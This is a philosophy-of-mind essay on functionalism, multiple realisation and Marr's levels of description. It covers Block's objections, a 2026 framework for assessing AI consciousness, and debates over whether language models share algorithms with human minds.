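A Psychofunctionalist can respond to the objection about the robot run by little men by requiring the robot to match human psychology more closely. Suppose that every psychological theory that is true of you is also true of the robot. One man fetches items from a list, another compares them with the latest input from the eyes, and so on. Block agrees that this gives an independent reason to think the robot has at least some mental states, because the science that explains yours applies to it equally well.

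Block objects to Psychofunctionalism because of what it leaves out. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and read their scientific journals. They seem about as different from us as other people do. Then psychologists from the two planets compare findings and discover that the underlying processes are very different. Abilities that are innate in one species are learned in the other. One species stores a great deal to reduce calculation, while the other calculates more to reduce storage. One reasons from many axioms with few rules, and the other from few axioms with many rules. A Martian might look up 37 × 24 in a memorised table where a human would work it out, but both would believe that the answer is 888.

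If human psychology defines mental states such as belief and enjoyment, then Martians, whose psychology differs from ours, have no beliefs and have never enjoyed a film. Block calls this crude human chauvinism. Speaks notes that Block is turning the argument from multiple realisation against a kind of functionalism. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who are functionalists themselves, make a similar complaint. They add that, on this view, a creature might fail to have a mind because its internal processors were better than ours.

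The obvious reply is to leave the subtle experiments out of the theory. The original printing of Block's paper, in *Perception and Cognition*, edited by Savage (1978), allows for psychological theories at several levels of abstractness. One might cover people who can suffer from weltschmerz (a weary sadness about the world), another all humans, and another humans and dogs. Two creatures could be equivalent under one theory but not under another. Humans and Martians would then share any state that belongs to a sufficiently abstract theory.

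Lycan's work suggests a more systematic version of this reply, because he denies that there is a single boundary between role and realiser. Johnson describes Lycan's invented example of a device that recognises faces. It contains an analyser, which codes the features of a face, and a "librarian", which looks for a match in memory. The analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that records each square as dark or light. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains photosensitive chemicals. The scanner helps to realise the analyser, but it also has its own role, which the light meter helps to realise.

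A Martian might also have a librarian and an analyser, but its analyser might measure the distances between features instead of using a grid. It would then share our way of recognising faces down to the level of the analyser and differ from us below that. Functionalists can therefore choose a level between common sense and the whole of human psychology, which gives them more options than Block's first premise suggests. But Lycan's picture does not specify the level at which a Martian must match us in order to share a belief. If we put belief at too high a level, we risk admitting the little men, and if we put it too low, we exclude the Martians.

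Johnson objects that Lycan places mental capacities in the same hierarchy as cells and molecules. A cell is composed of molecules, but a carrier of hereditary information is itself a segment of DNA, described by what it does. Johnson thinks mental capacities are related to brain activity as the carrier is related to DNA. If he is right, some of Lycan's levels are different descriptions of the same thing, and choosing between them is a choice of grain.

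### A psychology of every mind

Block himself proposes a solution to the Martian problem. Psychofunctionalists could define mental states by a "universal psychology", a theory that applies to every creature with a mind. Such a theory would exclude whatever is peculiar to humans or to Martians.

To develop a universal psychology, psychologists would need to know which creatures it has to cover. They could use behaviourism or common-sense functionalism to decide, but then universal psychology would be no better justified than the theory they used. We might as well accept that theory instead.

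Block does not regard this as fatal. Geneticists and linguists succeeded by starting with a rough, intuitive idea of their subject and looking for laws that covered most of it. Psychologists might likewise begin with creatures that obviously have minds and work outwards. They might end up replacing our single concept of belief with a family of belief-like states, and the result would depend partly on which creatures they met first. Many possible creatures would remain borderline cases. Block says that his problem about Martians disappears if universal psychology is possible, but he thinks we have no way of knowing whether it is.

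Research on short-term memory went through something like this on a small scale, when psychologists had to broaden a description based on hearing people to fit the findings about signers. If they had studied signers first, they might have taken equal skill at repeating digits forwards and backwards to be a basic feature of short-term memory. But they needed only some clear cases of short-term memory to broaden the description, and didn't first have to settle which creatures have minds. Fixing the domain therefore seems easier for a faculty than for the mind as a whole.

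### Inputs and outputs

A Ramsey sentence replaces only the mental terms, so even a perfect account of internal states would still need a description of inputs and outputs. Common-sense functionalists usually describe outputs as sounds or as movements of arms and legs. That description would exclude any snake-like creature with a mind, the creatures with wheels, and creatures that communicate and handle objects by emitting magnetic fields.

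Human beings can fail to fit these descriptions too. Block imagines that people have their brains taken out for cleaning, while radio links keep brain and body connected. If an accident destroys the body, the brain can still receive signals from artificial sense organs. It has nothing to move, but it would surely still think. A Psychofunctionalist can allow for this by counting nerve impulses as the inputs and outputs, but that denies minds to everything without neurons, including every machine.

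Block argues that a list of the inputs and outputs of every species, joined by "or", would not explain what all creatures in pain have in common and would leave out possible creatures that never exist. Functionalists had rejected lists of brain states for the same reasons.

The opposite approach is to number the inputs and outputs and say nothing else about them. The economy of Bolivia could then count as having a mind. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who arranges for the economy to match his own mind, using any economic quantities he likes to stand for his thoughts, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Unlike Putnam's rock, the economy would also match his mind in circumstances that never arise, because the sheik has set up the financial system to do so. Block takes it as a fixed point that the economy of Bolivia could not have mental states, however anyone manipulates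 it.

Block's last case is meant to explain why a better physical description of inputs and outputs is so hard to find. A person is so badly burned that their best way to communicate is through their brain waves. An exciting thought produces a pattern that listeners read as a dot, and a dull thought produces a dash. The listeners reply with bursts of electrical activity that give the person long or short afterimages. Parts of the person's brain are now also input and output devices. Functionalists hold that no physical description of the states that realise thoughts fits all and only creatures with minds. If so, no physical description of inputs and outputs does either, because in cases like this they are partly made up of the same states.

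A functionalist could avoid physical descriptions and specify inputs and outputs by the information they carry. An input might be anything that carries the information that there is milk on the table, whether through eyes or a magnetic sense. An output might be anything that gets the milk into a glass, or that lets a nurse know the patient is thirsty. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend a related view they call "arm's length" functionalism. They require a system to have the right kind of connection to its environment, so they deny that the people of China would have a mental life like ours if those people merely passed numbers around without controlling a robot. The sheik's economy fails for the same reason, because the balance of payments has no natural connection to the things he thinks about.

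This handles the snakes, the machines and the burned patient, but "information" needs a definition. If one thing carries information about another whenever the two reliably vary together, as tree rings do with a tree's age, then grain prices carry information about the harvest, and the economy has some real inputs after all. If information is a message that someone understands, the definition uses a mental term, which Block rules out because functionalists set out to define the mind in non-mental terms. He rejects "punching the offending person" as a description of an output for the same reason. A workable definition would have to fall between the two, perhaps by requiring that the system use the correlation to guide what it does.

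### A burden of proof

Block says that his argument about inputs and outputs is not conclusive. Functionalists had argued that it was very hard to see what physical state all creatures in pain could share, and that anyone who believed in such a state should at least sketch it. Block makes the same demand of functionalists about inputs and outputs. A functionalist who dismisses it weakens one of the main arguments for functionalism.

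A burden of this kind is easier to meet than a refutation, because the functionalist needs only a plausible sketch of a description that avoids both errors. The proposal about information may be the start of one. The little men also create a burden. Block thinks it is so strange to suppose that they jointly feel an itch that functionalists must give us a reason to believe their theory. How strong a reason they must give depends on how strange one finds the supposition, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson evidently do not find it very strange in the case of belief.

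### Experience and cognitive faculties

The argument seems stronger for experience than for cognition, because belief appears to depend on functional organisation in a way that experience may not. Block imagines identical twins, one of whom receives lenses at birth that swap red and green. At 21 they use colour words in the same way and are functionally equivalent, yet grass may look to one of them as fire engines look to the other. He finds it hard to construct a parallel case for belief. If one person believes that the shop is open and the bank is shut, and another believes the reverse, they will act differently in some situation.

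The contrast is not exact. In a footnote, Block describes someone in a remote Arctic village who has unknowingly worn the lenses and then also confuses the words "red" and "green". The two errors cancel out, so he calls a green patch "green" but believes it is red. His belief is false even though his functional organisation is normal. This seems to affect only beliefs closely tied to how things look.

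Block accepts that even a robot run by little men could remember things. Psychologists might discover that remembering something consists in having stored a sentence-like item that expresses it. If so, and one of the men in the robot that more closely imitates a person has stored such an item, there is reason to say that the robot remembers, but no comparable reason to say that it feels anything. Block suggests that experience may depend on the physical or chemical nature of the brain, and that pain may combine a feeling with a role. Patients who have had frontal lobotomies, for example, often report that they still have pains but no longer mind them.

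Block later drew a similar distinction within consciousness. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block 1995) separates phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of a state for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. The doubts about the little men apply mainly to phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is defined by how a state can be used, so a functional description suits it much better.

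The argument about inputs and outputs is also somewhat weaker when applied to a faculty, because it depends on the functionalist's commitment to defining the mind in non-mental terms. A psychologist who asks whether two creatures share a kind of memory has no such commitment, and can describe the inputs as whatever the creatures perceive and the outputs as whatever they recall.

The Martians are still a problem for functional accounts of faculties, but a milder one than for accounts of belief. Doing badly on some subtle test would be an absurd reason to deny that Martians have beliefs. But suppose a Martian can hear five hundred names and keep them all available indefinitely, without rehearsal. It certainly remembers the names, but nothing in it plays the role of a small store that loses old items as new ones arrive, so it may be accurate to say that it has no short-term memory.

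## Marr's levels as coarser and finer descriptions

Lycan allowed any number of levels between a person's beliefs and the chemistry of their brain. Cognitive scientists more often work with three, taken from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, argued that nobody completely understands an information-processing device until they can describe it at all three levels. The top level covers what the device computes and why. The middle level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns one into the other. The bottom level is the physical hardware. Marr named the top level "computational theory", which can be confusing because many philosophers use "computational" for the middle one.

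Sorting is a simple example. Suppose you want to put a row of eight cards, each with a different name on it, in alphabetical order. In a bubble sort, you move along the row, compare each card with the next, and swap the two if they are in the wrong order. The first pass takes seven comparisons and carries the alphabetically last card to the end of the row. The next pass can skip that card, so it takes six. A full bubble sort takes 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 comparisons.

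A merge sort starts by dividing the cards into four pairs and putting each pair in order, which takes four comparisons. It then merges the pairs into two sorted rows of four, and the two rows into one. To merge two sorted rows, you compare their first cards, take whichever comes earlier in the alphabet, and repeat until one row is empty. Merging two pairs takes at most three comparisons, because the last card needs no comparison, and merging two rows of four takes at most seven. The total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 17 comparisons.

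Both procedures leave the cards in the same order, so they match at the top level, but they differ at the middle one. A laptop or a librarian could follow either. Marr mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by the same unbeatable method as many ordinary programs.

### Why the computation suits the task

Marr's top level covers both what a device computes and why it computes that and not something else, so a list of inputs and outputs gives only half of it. In Marr's example of a supermarket cash register, the reasons come from what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether we divide them into two piles and pay for each separately. If we return an item, we should get back what we paid for it. Multiplying the prices would break these rules, since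 one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. Mathematicians can prove that only addition meets all the conditions, so a register should add.

In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) gives a similar explanation of how we see depth with two eyes. The visual system has to match each mark in the left eye's image with the same mark in the right eye's. A mark on a physical surface can be in only one place at a time, so it should have only one match. Matter also holds together, so depth should change smoothly almost everywhere. These two facts explain why a system that follows the corresponding rules will usually get depth right. Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote an algorithm that followed these rules. Experiments on human perception later convinced them that the brain uses a different algorithm, so they replaced theirs but kept the top-level theory.

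The "why" also affects grain, because it determines which outputs count as the same. Suppose two of the eight cards say "Smith". The usual versions of bubble sort and merge sort leave the two Smiths in their original order, while quicksort, another common method, may reverse them. If the cards are there to help people find names, all three methods do the same job. If the librarian wants the older Smith card to stay in front, quicksort does a different job from the other two. A table of inputs and outputs would show the reversal, but whether it matters depends on the purpose of the sorting.

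### Maps from fine to coarse

In September 2026 a group from Google DeepMind and several universities restated Marr's levels more formally, as part of a long report on how to judge whether AI systems are conscious. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat each level as a set of possible states and connect the levels with two maps:

g: S_impl → S_alg

h: S_alg → S_comp

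S_impl contains the physical states of a system in full detail, S_alg contains the states of its algorithm, and S_comp describes only what it computes. The maps g, from S_impl to S_alg, and h, from S_alg to S_comp, are both many-to-one. If a laptop and a librarian are at the same point in the same merge sort, g takes the charges in the laptop's memory and the cards on the librarian's table to the same algorithmic state. The map h takes merge sort and bubble sort to the same description, "puts names in alphabetical order". Systems in exactly the same physical state must have the same algorithm, but that algorithm can also run on physically different systems, so multiple realisation is just a consequence of describing things coarsely. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean any material could realise a given role.

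For this to work, a state has to include the rules a system is following as well as the cards. A half-sorted row might have come from either procedure, so the row alone does not determine the algorithmic state.

The map g must also fit what happens next. If any grouping of physical states would do, Putnam could choose one under which a rock sorts cards. We can rule this out by requiring

g(N(s)) = A(g(s))

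where s is a physical state, N(s) is the state that the hardware reaches once it has finished one step of the algorithm, and A is the algorithm's own rule for that step. In words, letting the hardware run and then coarse-graining should give the same result as coarse-graining first and then applying the rule. As Chalmers argued, this must hold even for rows of cards that nobody ever deals.

### The critical level

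Chandaria and colleagues use the maps to ask which level consciousness depends on. They call this the critical level and define it as the coarsest level that keeps every distinction relevant to consciousness. At a coarser level, a conscious system and an unconscious one could have the same description, while a finer level would add distinctions that make no difference to consciousness. Behaviourists put the critical level at the top of Marr's scheme. Those who think the right algorithm is enough for consciousness put it in the middle, and those who think consciousness needs biology put it at the bottom. If a theory has requirements at several levels, the finest of them is the critical level.

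The level of description you need depends on your purpose. If you only want the cards in order, the top level is enough. If you pay the librarian by the comparison, you need the middle level, because an algorithm that makes many comparisons, such as bubble sort, will cost you more. If you are worried that the laptop will overheat, you need the bottom level, which describes the hardware.

Marr's levels also help with an old objection to computer consciousness, which goes back to the philosopher John Searle. It holds that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane does not make anything wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really does add, because addition, unlike wetness, depends only on the levels above the hardware. The objection therefore assumes that consciousness depends on the hardware as wetness does, which is what it was supposed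 to show. Memory seems closer to addition, because a program that takes in a list and later gives it back has really kept the list.

### Five levels instead of three

Marr's bottom level covers several things that theorists of consciousness want to keep apart, so Chandaria and colleagues divide it into three. Their five levels run from the coarsest to the finest:

1. The behavioural level covers only what goes in and what comes out. It corresponds to Marr's top level without the "why".
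2. The computational functional level is the algorithm.
3. The intrinsic causal-structure level is the pattern in which the physical parts affect one another. A simulation of a brain on an ordinary chip might match the brain at Level 2 but not here, because the chip's wiring is nothing like the brain's.
4. The organismic level covers how a living thing keeps itself going, for instance by regulating its energy or temperature.
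5. The organism-environment level adds the way its senses and movements connect it to its surroundings.

Chandaria and colleagues admit that one could just as well define ten levels or a hundred. They include a level only if some serious theory holds that consciousness depends on it and the properties that matter to that theory cannot be expressed at the next coarser level. They can add a level if someone proposes a theory that needs it.

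This rule suits a survey of a dispute, but it makes the list depend on which theories people happen to have proposed. A list for short-term memory would probably look different, because psychologists disagree about whether its items fade or push one another out, and both possibilities fall within Level 2.

Going from Level 2 to Level 3 adds detail about the same system, but going from Level 4 to Level 5 widens the system to include its surroundings, so the five levels do not form a single scale of detail. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a branching structure would represent some theories more faithfully than a single chain.

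### Credences for language models

To assess a particular system, Chandaria and colleagues list 37 indicators of consciousness, spread over the five levels. For each level i, their model uses the indicators to estimate P(Cᵢ | E). This is the probability, given the evidence E, that the system has the kind of organisation that theorists at that level think is enough for consciousness. The model then averages the five estimates:

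P(C | E) = Σ P(L* = i) × P(Cᵢ | E)

Here P(L* = i) is the probability a person assigns to Level i being the critical level.

They tried two readings of the evidence about current language models. On the generous reading, a language model has most of the indicators at Levels 1 and 2 and almost none at the levels below. On the sceptical reading, all it can do is pass tests in which people judge whether its conversation seems conscious. They also included a fly, which has all the indicators at Levels 4 and 5 but only some of the others.

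| | Equal weights | 80% on Levels 1 and 2 | 80% on Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, generous reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptical reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |

A human comes out at 1.000 and a thermostat at 0.000 under all three weightings.

The results for language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They show how much the answer depends on one's assumptions, not how likely language models are to be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues stipulated which indicators each system has and describe these entries as fabricated for illustration.

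In the generous row, equal weights give Levels 1 and 2 a combined 40% of the weight, and the result is 0.397. When they have 80%, the result is 0.793. So P(Cᵢ | E) must be close to 1 for these two levels and close to 0 for the other three, and the result is almost equal to the weight that someone chose to put on Levels 1 and 2.

Research might settle which row is right, because that disagreement is about language models. For example, people may disagree about whether a model's reports about its own states have any connection with what it does next. The disagreement about the columns is about grain, and no further evidence about language models could settle it in this weighting scheme, because everyone chooses their weights before looking at the evidence.

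The fly and the language model differ partly because evidence at a fine level counts for more. In Chandaria and colleagues' model, a system with the right fine-grained organisation is likely to have the right coarse-grained organisation too, but the reverse inference is much weaker. They considered making the inference from fine to coarse certain, but set its probability at 0.8 in their examples after considering a fully conscious patient who is so completely paralysed that not even the eyes can move. This patient has the right organisation at Level 2 but shows none of the behaviour that matters at Level 1. The maps guarantee that a person's physical state fixes their algorithm and behaviour, but that behaviour might not be recognisable as a sign of consciousness.

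### Different grains within one level

Choosing one of Marr's levels leaves much of the question of grain open, because you can describe an algorithm in more or less detail. Some versions of bubble sort stop as soon as a pass makes no swaps. If the cards are already in order, such a version stops after 7 comparisons, while the full version makes 28. The two versions are the same algorithm if "bubble sort" just means repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, but different algorithms if the description includes a rule for when to stop. In merge sort, you can finish the left half of the row before you touch the right, or you can put all four pairs in order first. Both versions make exactly the same comparisons, but in a different order.

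The same question arises for short-term memory. Marr included the choice of representation in the middle level, so speakers and signers differ at that level if the description specifies the code they rehearse in, and match if it doesn't.

Chandaria and colleagues note that the question of grain comes up again within each of their levels. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, one of the group, has called this the specificity problem. The group suggests writing any disputed detail, such as a capacity limit, as an explicit extra condition on the level. This makes the choice of grain visible but doesn't settle it.

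Even the number of levels is a choice. In 1976 Marr used four, because he separated basic components, such as neurons and transistors, from the mechanisms they make up. His examples of mechanisms include memories that find an item by its address and memories that find it by its content. The difference between the two clearly belongs to the level of mechanisms if there are four levels, but with three it could fall under either algorithm or hardware. Two people using Marr's three levels might therefore disagree about whether the two memories ran the same algorithm.

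Marr meant his levels to help people explain a device, which requires all of them. He did not offer them as a test of whether two devices share a faculty. If two memories match at the top level but differ in the middle, we can use the levels to describe both facts, but we still need a reason to say that one of them determines whether the memories share a faculty. The term "critical level" names the level that determines this but does not include a method for finding it.

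### One system, several algorithms

Shagrir's point that one physical system may implement several automata applies to algorithms too, so speaking of "the" algorithm of a system can be misleading. Suppose a laptop is sorting names by running a merge sort written in the programming language Python. It is also running the Python interpreter, whose procedure is roughly to read the next instruction, carry it out and move on. Both descriptions are correct, and each has its own map from the laptop's physical states. If a second laptop runs a bubble sort in Python, the two machines share the interpreter's algorithm but use different sorting algorithms.

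Someone who asks whether two minds use the same algorithm therefore has to specify which algorithm they mean. This is easy for the laptops, because programmers wrote the sorting program and the interpreter separately. Nobody wrote the brain's algorithms, so researchers have to find out which descriptions fit the brain, and several might.

### What a match at the top reveals

The maps between levels go only from fine to coarse. *On levels* (Morton, 1983) discusses work by Edward Stabler that applies this point to language and concludes that a true linguistic theory would not specify the procedure people use to process a sentence. More generally, in Morton's summary, a higher-level description never entails a particular lower-level one.

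This issue came up again in a 2026 debate about language models in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) proposed that language models can serve as "model systems" for research on human language. They based this partly on convergence, the idea that systems that solve the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms.

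Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that language models are good models of people at any of Marr's levels. As part of his objection about algorithms, he imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year they have read nearly everything humans ever wrote and become brilliant conversationalists. They let scientists examine their "brain-boxes" freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect what happens in those boxes to correspond to what happens in human minds. The aliens match us at the top level, but they came to do so in a completely different way.

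One of Resnik's real examples is that sharks and dolphins both catch prey in the sea, but sharks detect it by its electric field and dolphins by echoes. Another is that programmers can compute the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it, in two ways. One method works forwards and reaches the tenth number with 8 additions. The other works backwards, breaking each number down into the two before it and recalculating them every time they appear, and needs 54 additions. Resnik also points out that medical researchers choose animals for known similarities in mechanism rather than overall resemblance to humans. They study influenza in ferrets, for example, because they already know that ferrets' lungs work like ours. He thinks we lack similar evidence about the mechanisms of language models.

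Convergence arguments do have some force, as sorting shows. If we know only that a machine puts eight cards in order, it might be using any method. If we also know that it never needs more than 17 comparisons, we can rule out the full bubble sort. But we can't conclude that it uses merge sort. It might instead take the cards one at a time and find each card's place among those already in order by comparing it with the middle one and halving the range each time, which also takes at most 17 comparisons. The more a task demands, the fewer algorithms can do it. Convergence in language therefore depends on whether its demands leave only one family of algorithms. Resnik thinks this is less likely for language than for recognising objects by sight, because language involves several very different subproblems.

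Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept that convergence might not happen and that researchers must be clear about which level they mean. They are more confident in convergence than Resnik is, partly because they think people process sounds, grammar and meaning together, and that language is therefore more like vision than he allows. They also cite research that found parallels between the structures linguists describe and those inside language models. They find it hard to imagine that examining the aliens' brains would teach us nothing about our own. Similarly, if dolphins were scientists and could study sharks, they would learn a lot about catching prey, including which parts of their own method were unnecessary.

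This is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't answer Resnik's question. The dolphins learn from the sharks even though the two mechanisms differ, so the usefulness of the comparison is no evidence that the mechanisms are alike. The parallels inside language models are relevant evidence because researchers found them by examining the models' mechanisms directly.

The other relevant evidence comes from errors. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and evidence from human perception led him and Poggio to give up their first account of depth vision. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026), another commentary in the same exchange, describes evidence of this kind about language. People find a word harder to read when it is unlikely in its context, and even simple language models supply probabilities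 that predict this quite well, but the predictions sometimes fail. The probabilities don't separate how strongly words are associated from how much the context leads a reader to expect them. "Served", for example, goes naturally with waitresses and customers, but someone who has just read "the waitress that the customer" has little reason to expect it next. Nair and Phillips cite studies in which the probabilities do not match how people cope with such role reversals, or with sentences that seem grammatical until one looks closely.

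Predicting ordinary reading is weaker evidence about algorithms. Nair, Resnik and two colleagues have built a different kind of model, in which each stage of processing predicts the activity of the stage below it and receives the prediction errors in return. Nair and Phillips report that it predicts how people read natural text about as well as a language model of similar size. Two different procedures therefore fit the same data, and at most one can be how people read, unless both correctly describe one process at different grains.

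Futrell and Mahowald take that last possibility seriously for grammar. Many linguists describe sentences as trees built by formal rules. Others emphasise patterns in which words occur together, and language models come from this second tradition. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a language model might do both, using its learned numerical patterns to implement the formal rules. If so, a person and a language model could share an algorithm when described in terms of formal rules but differ when described in terms of numerical patterns. Anyone claiming that the two have what the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called strong equivalence, a match in procedure as well as in results, would have to say at which of these grains the procedures match.

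## Whether a detailed role can be realised only in brains

Putnam's case against equating mental states with brain states depended on multiple realisation being common in nature. He argued in 1967 that people and octopuses can both be hungry, but their brains are so different that they probably have no physical state in common, so hunger cannot be a particular brain state. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, replied that this comparison describes hunger and brain states at different grains.

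"Hungry" is a coarse description, which ignores what an animal eats and how it looks for food. Philosophers describe the two brains much more finely, since they count any anatomical difference. There are four ways to combine the grains:

| | Brains described coarsely | Brains described finely |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger described coarsely | One mental state, one brain state | One mental state, two brain states |
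| Hunger described finely | Two mental states, one brain state | Two mental states, two brain states |

Multiple realisation appears only when we describe hunger coarsely and brains finely. Bechtel and Mundale think a fair comparison describes both at the same grain. If we describe hunger coarsely enough for humans and octopuses to share it, we should also overlook the differences between their brains. At a fine grain their brains differ, but so does their hunger, because the two animals want different foods and get them in different ways.

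Beliefs can also be defined broadly or narrowly. The belief that it is about to rain could be whatever state makes a creature avoid getting wet, or the state that makes someone look for an umbrella. A dog that runs indoors might have the belief in the broad sense, but not in the narrow one. If we use the broad sense to say that the dog and its owner share a belief, Bechtel and Mundale would have us describe the two brains just as broadly.

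### Brain maps and what they cover

Bechtel and Mundale's evidence that brains match at a coarse grain comes from how neuroscientists map them. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of 1909 is still a common reference, divided the surface of the brain into areas by their cell types and the thickness of their layers. He studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and gave an area the same number in every species where he thought he had found it. Daniel Felleman and David van Essen later distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, expecting human brains to be organised similarly. Researchers who scan human brains average the results over many people, which would blur them if each person's brain did the same task in a different place.

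These maps have also helped psychologists divide up mental abilities. In the early 1980s, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish a pathway that identifies objects from one that locates them. Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed this division from behaviour alone. In a longer version of the paper (1999), they used this record against philosophers who had inferred from multiple realisation that neuroscience would be little help in understanding thought.

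The evidence is good for mammals but does not extend to the octopus. All of Brodmann's species were mammals, which inherited the main layout of their brains from common ancestors, and an octopus has no cerebral cortex to divide into numbered areas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports a similar objection from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. He says we should test whether one function has several realisers by comparing different brains with similar abilities, whereas Bechtel and Mundale compared brain areas with a shared origin.

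A better test comes from fish that find their way by sensing distortions in their own electric fields, and that adjust their signals when another fish's signal interferes. This behaviour evolved more than once. Brian Keeley reviewed the research on it and concluded that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, but that knowing the mechanisms still helps to explain it.

Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, generalise Keeley's conclusion. They think Bechtel and Mundale's argument needs the premise that if a mental state had several realisers, studying those realisers could not guide psychology. They reject this premise because a realiser always limits what it can realise. A drinks machine that keeps track of credit only with a four-position wheel cannot distinguish five amounts of credit, and that is worth knowing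 even if other machines use switches.

Finding an ability in the same place in two brains would not settle the matter either. Kenneth Aizawa points out in a blog discussion, *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, that a single location does not guarantee a single realiser. The two brains might have different circuits in that area.

### What would it mean to match the grains?

John Zerilli argues that nobody could follow the advice to match grains, and that the advice misleadingly suggests anyone who did would almost certainly find one brain state for each mental state. He thinks we instead need a principled way to decide which differences between two systems matter.

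We have no common scale for the grain of mental descriptions and brain descriptions. Aizawa raised this problem in an earlier discussion, *What is “the grain problem”?*. He could see how mental descriptions become finer, as in going from vision to colour vision to normal three-colour vision, but not what the corresponding series for the brain would be. Going from brain cell to neuron to pyramidal cell also gives finer descriptions, but a pyramidal cell does not realise normal colour vision.

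The philosopher Pete Mandik suggested matching "seeing", "identifying objects by sight" and "identifying them by colour" with processing in progressively narrower parts of the visual system. Aizawa replied that this works only within a group of similar species. The series would also have to include a description of the brain coarse enough to cover both humans and octopuses, and one fine enough to cover a single person's hunger at one moment.

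We could describe both brains as containing "whatever neural system monitors the body's energy reserves and starts the search for food". That covers the octopus, but it describes a functional role. If we allow coarse brain descriptions of this kind, a coarse mental state will always have a matching brain state, but only because we have described the same role twice. We could not tell from the match whether the two brains play the role by similar means.

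Even without a common scale, there is some use in Bechtel and Mundale's warning not to count every difference between two brains as a difference between realisers. But if two brains differ anatomically in 500 ways, three of those differences might affect how hunger works, and we need some way to identify them.

### When does a difference in mechanism count?

Shapiro proposed a test based on corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisers, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. He thought the same of steel and aluminium corkscrews, since both metals are rigid enough for the job. A corkscrew with one lever and one with a pair of wings are better candidates for different realisers, because they apply force in different ways.

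Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed this idea in a paper of 2012 and in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems are different realisers of one function only if:

1. the science that studies the function puts them in the same category;
2. the science that studies the mechanisms puts them in different categories;
3. the differences between the mechanisms are among the features that enable each system to perform the function; and
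4. those differences do more than explain why one system performs the function slightly differently from the other.

The last condition excludes many cases that philosophers had found convincing as examples of multiple realisation. In one, experimenters redirected the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but they did worse on visual tests than ordinary ferrets. Polger and Shapiro therefore deny that this is one function with two realisers, since the ferrets' vision differs as well as their wiring.

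The neuroscientist and philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that living things often maintain a function when the underlying mechanism changes, and that this condition would probably exclude many such cases. The ferrets share the ability to see with other ferrets, but they do not see equally well. So applying Polger and Shapiro's conditions still requires choosing how finely to describe the function, even if the conditions make clearer what depends on that choice.

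Their treatment of eyes illustrates this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 2012 paper denied that eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects are different realisers of the same kind, because their different light-sensitive chemicals make them respond to different wavelengths. The 2016 book accepts them as different realisers. The two verdicts are compatible if the first is about the chemicals and the second is about the lenses. Different chemicals change which light an eye can detect, but one large lens and hundreds of small ones are two ways of finding out where light is coming from.

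Human colour vision is harder to classify. In *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022), Aizawa discusses a pigment in the eye that has two common versions, which differ in one amino acid and absorb slightly different wavelengths best. Men with either version can pass the Ishihara test, in which people read numerals made of coloured dots. Aizawa and Carl Gillett count this as one faculty, normal colour vision, with two realisers. Polger and Shapiro reply that the pigments just explain small individual differences in how people see colours.

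Aizawa answers with an example from later in the chain of reactions. The protein transducin, which passes on the signal after a pigment has absorbed light, also varies between people. The light's wavelength has no further effect after absorption, so he argues that these variations do not affect which colours people can tell apart. That would satisfy the fourth condition. But he infers from known mutations that the different versions of the protein probably work differently, and does not cite measurements of people who have different versions and identical colour vision.

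Polger and Shapiro also complain that Aizawa and Gillett would count a difference of a single molecule as a new realiser. Aizawa denies this, because a difference counts only if it affects a property that contributes to the faculty. The two pigments differ in electrical polarity as well as in the light they absorb, but he thinks the difference in polarity doesn't count because polarity contributes nothing to colour vision.

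Aizawa and Gillett find further variation in the primary visual cortex, where the arrangement of cells that respond to lines at particular angles differs from one animal to another. Even in one adult animal, a small percentage of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over months. Aizawa and Gillett admit that nobody has yet connected these differences to a particular mental ability, so this evidence for multiple realisation is indirect.

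Scientists sometimes respond to such discoveries by splitting a faculty, as they have split memory into several kinds. If they always did so, every faculty would have only one realiser. In *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, Aizawa and Gillett (2011) conclude that whether scientists split a faculty depends on the faculty and on what psychologists need from their theories. Vision researchers, for example, have not said that men with different pigments have different faculties.

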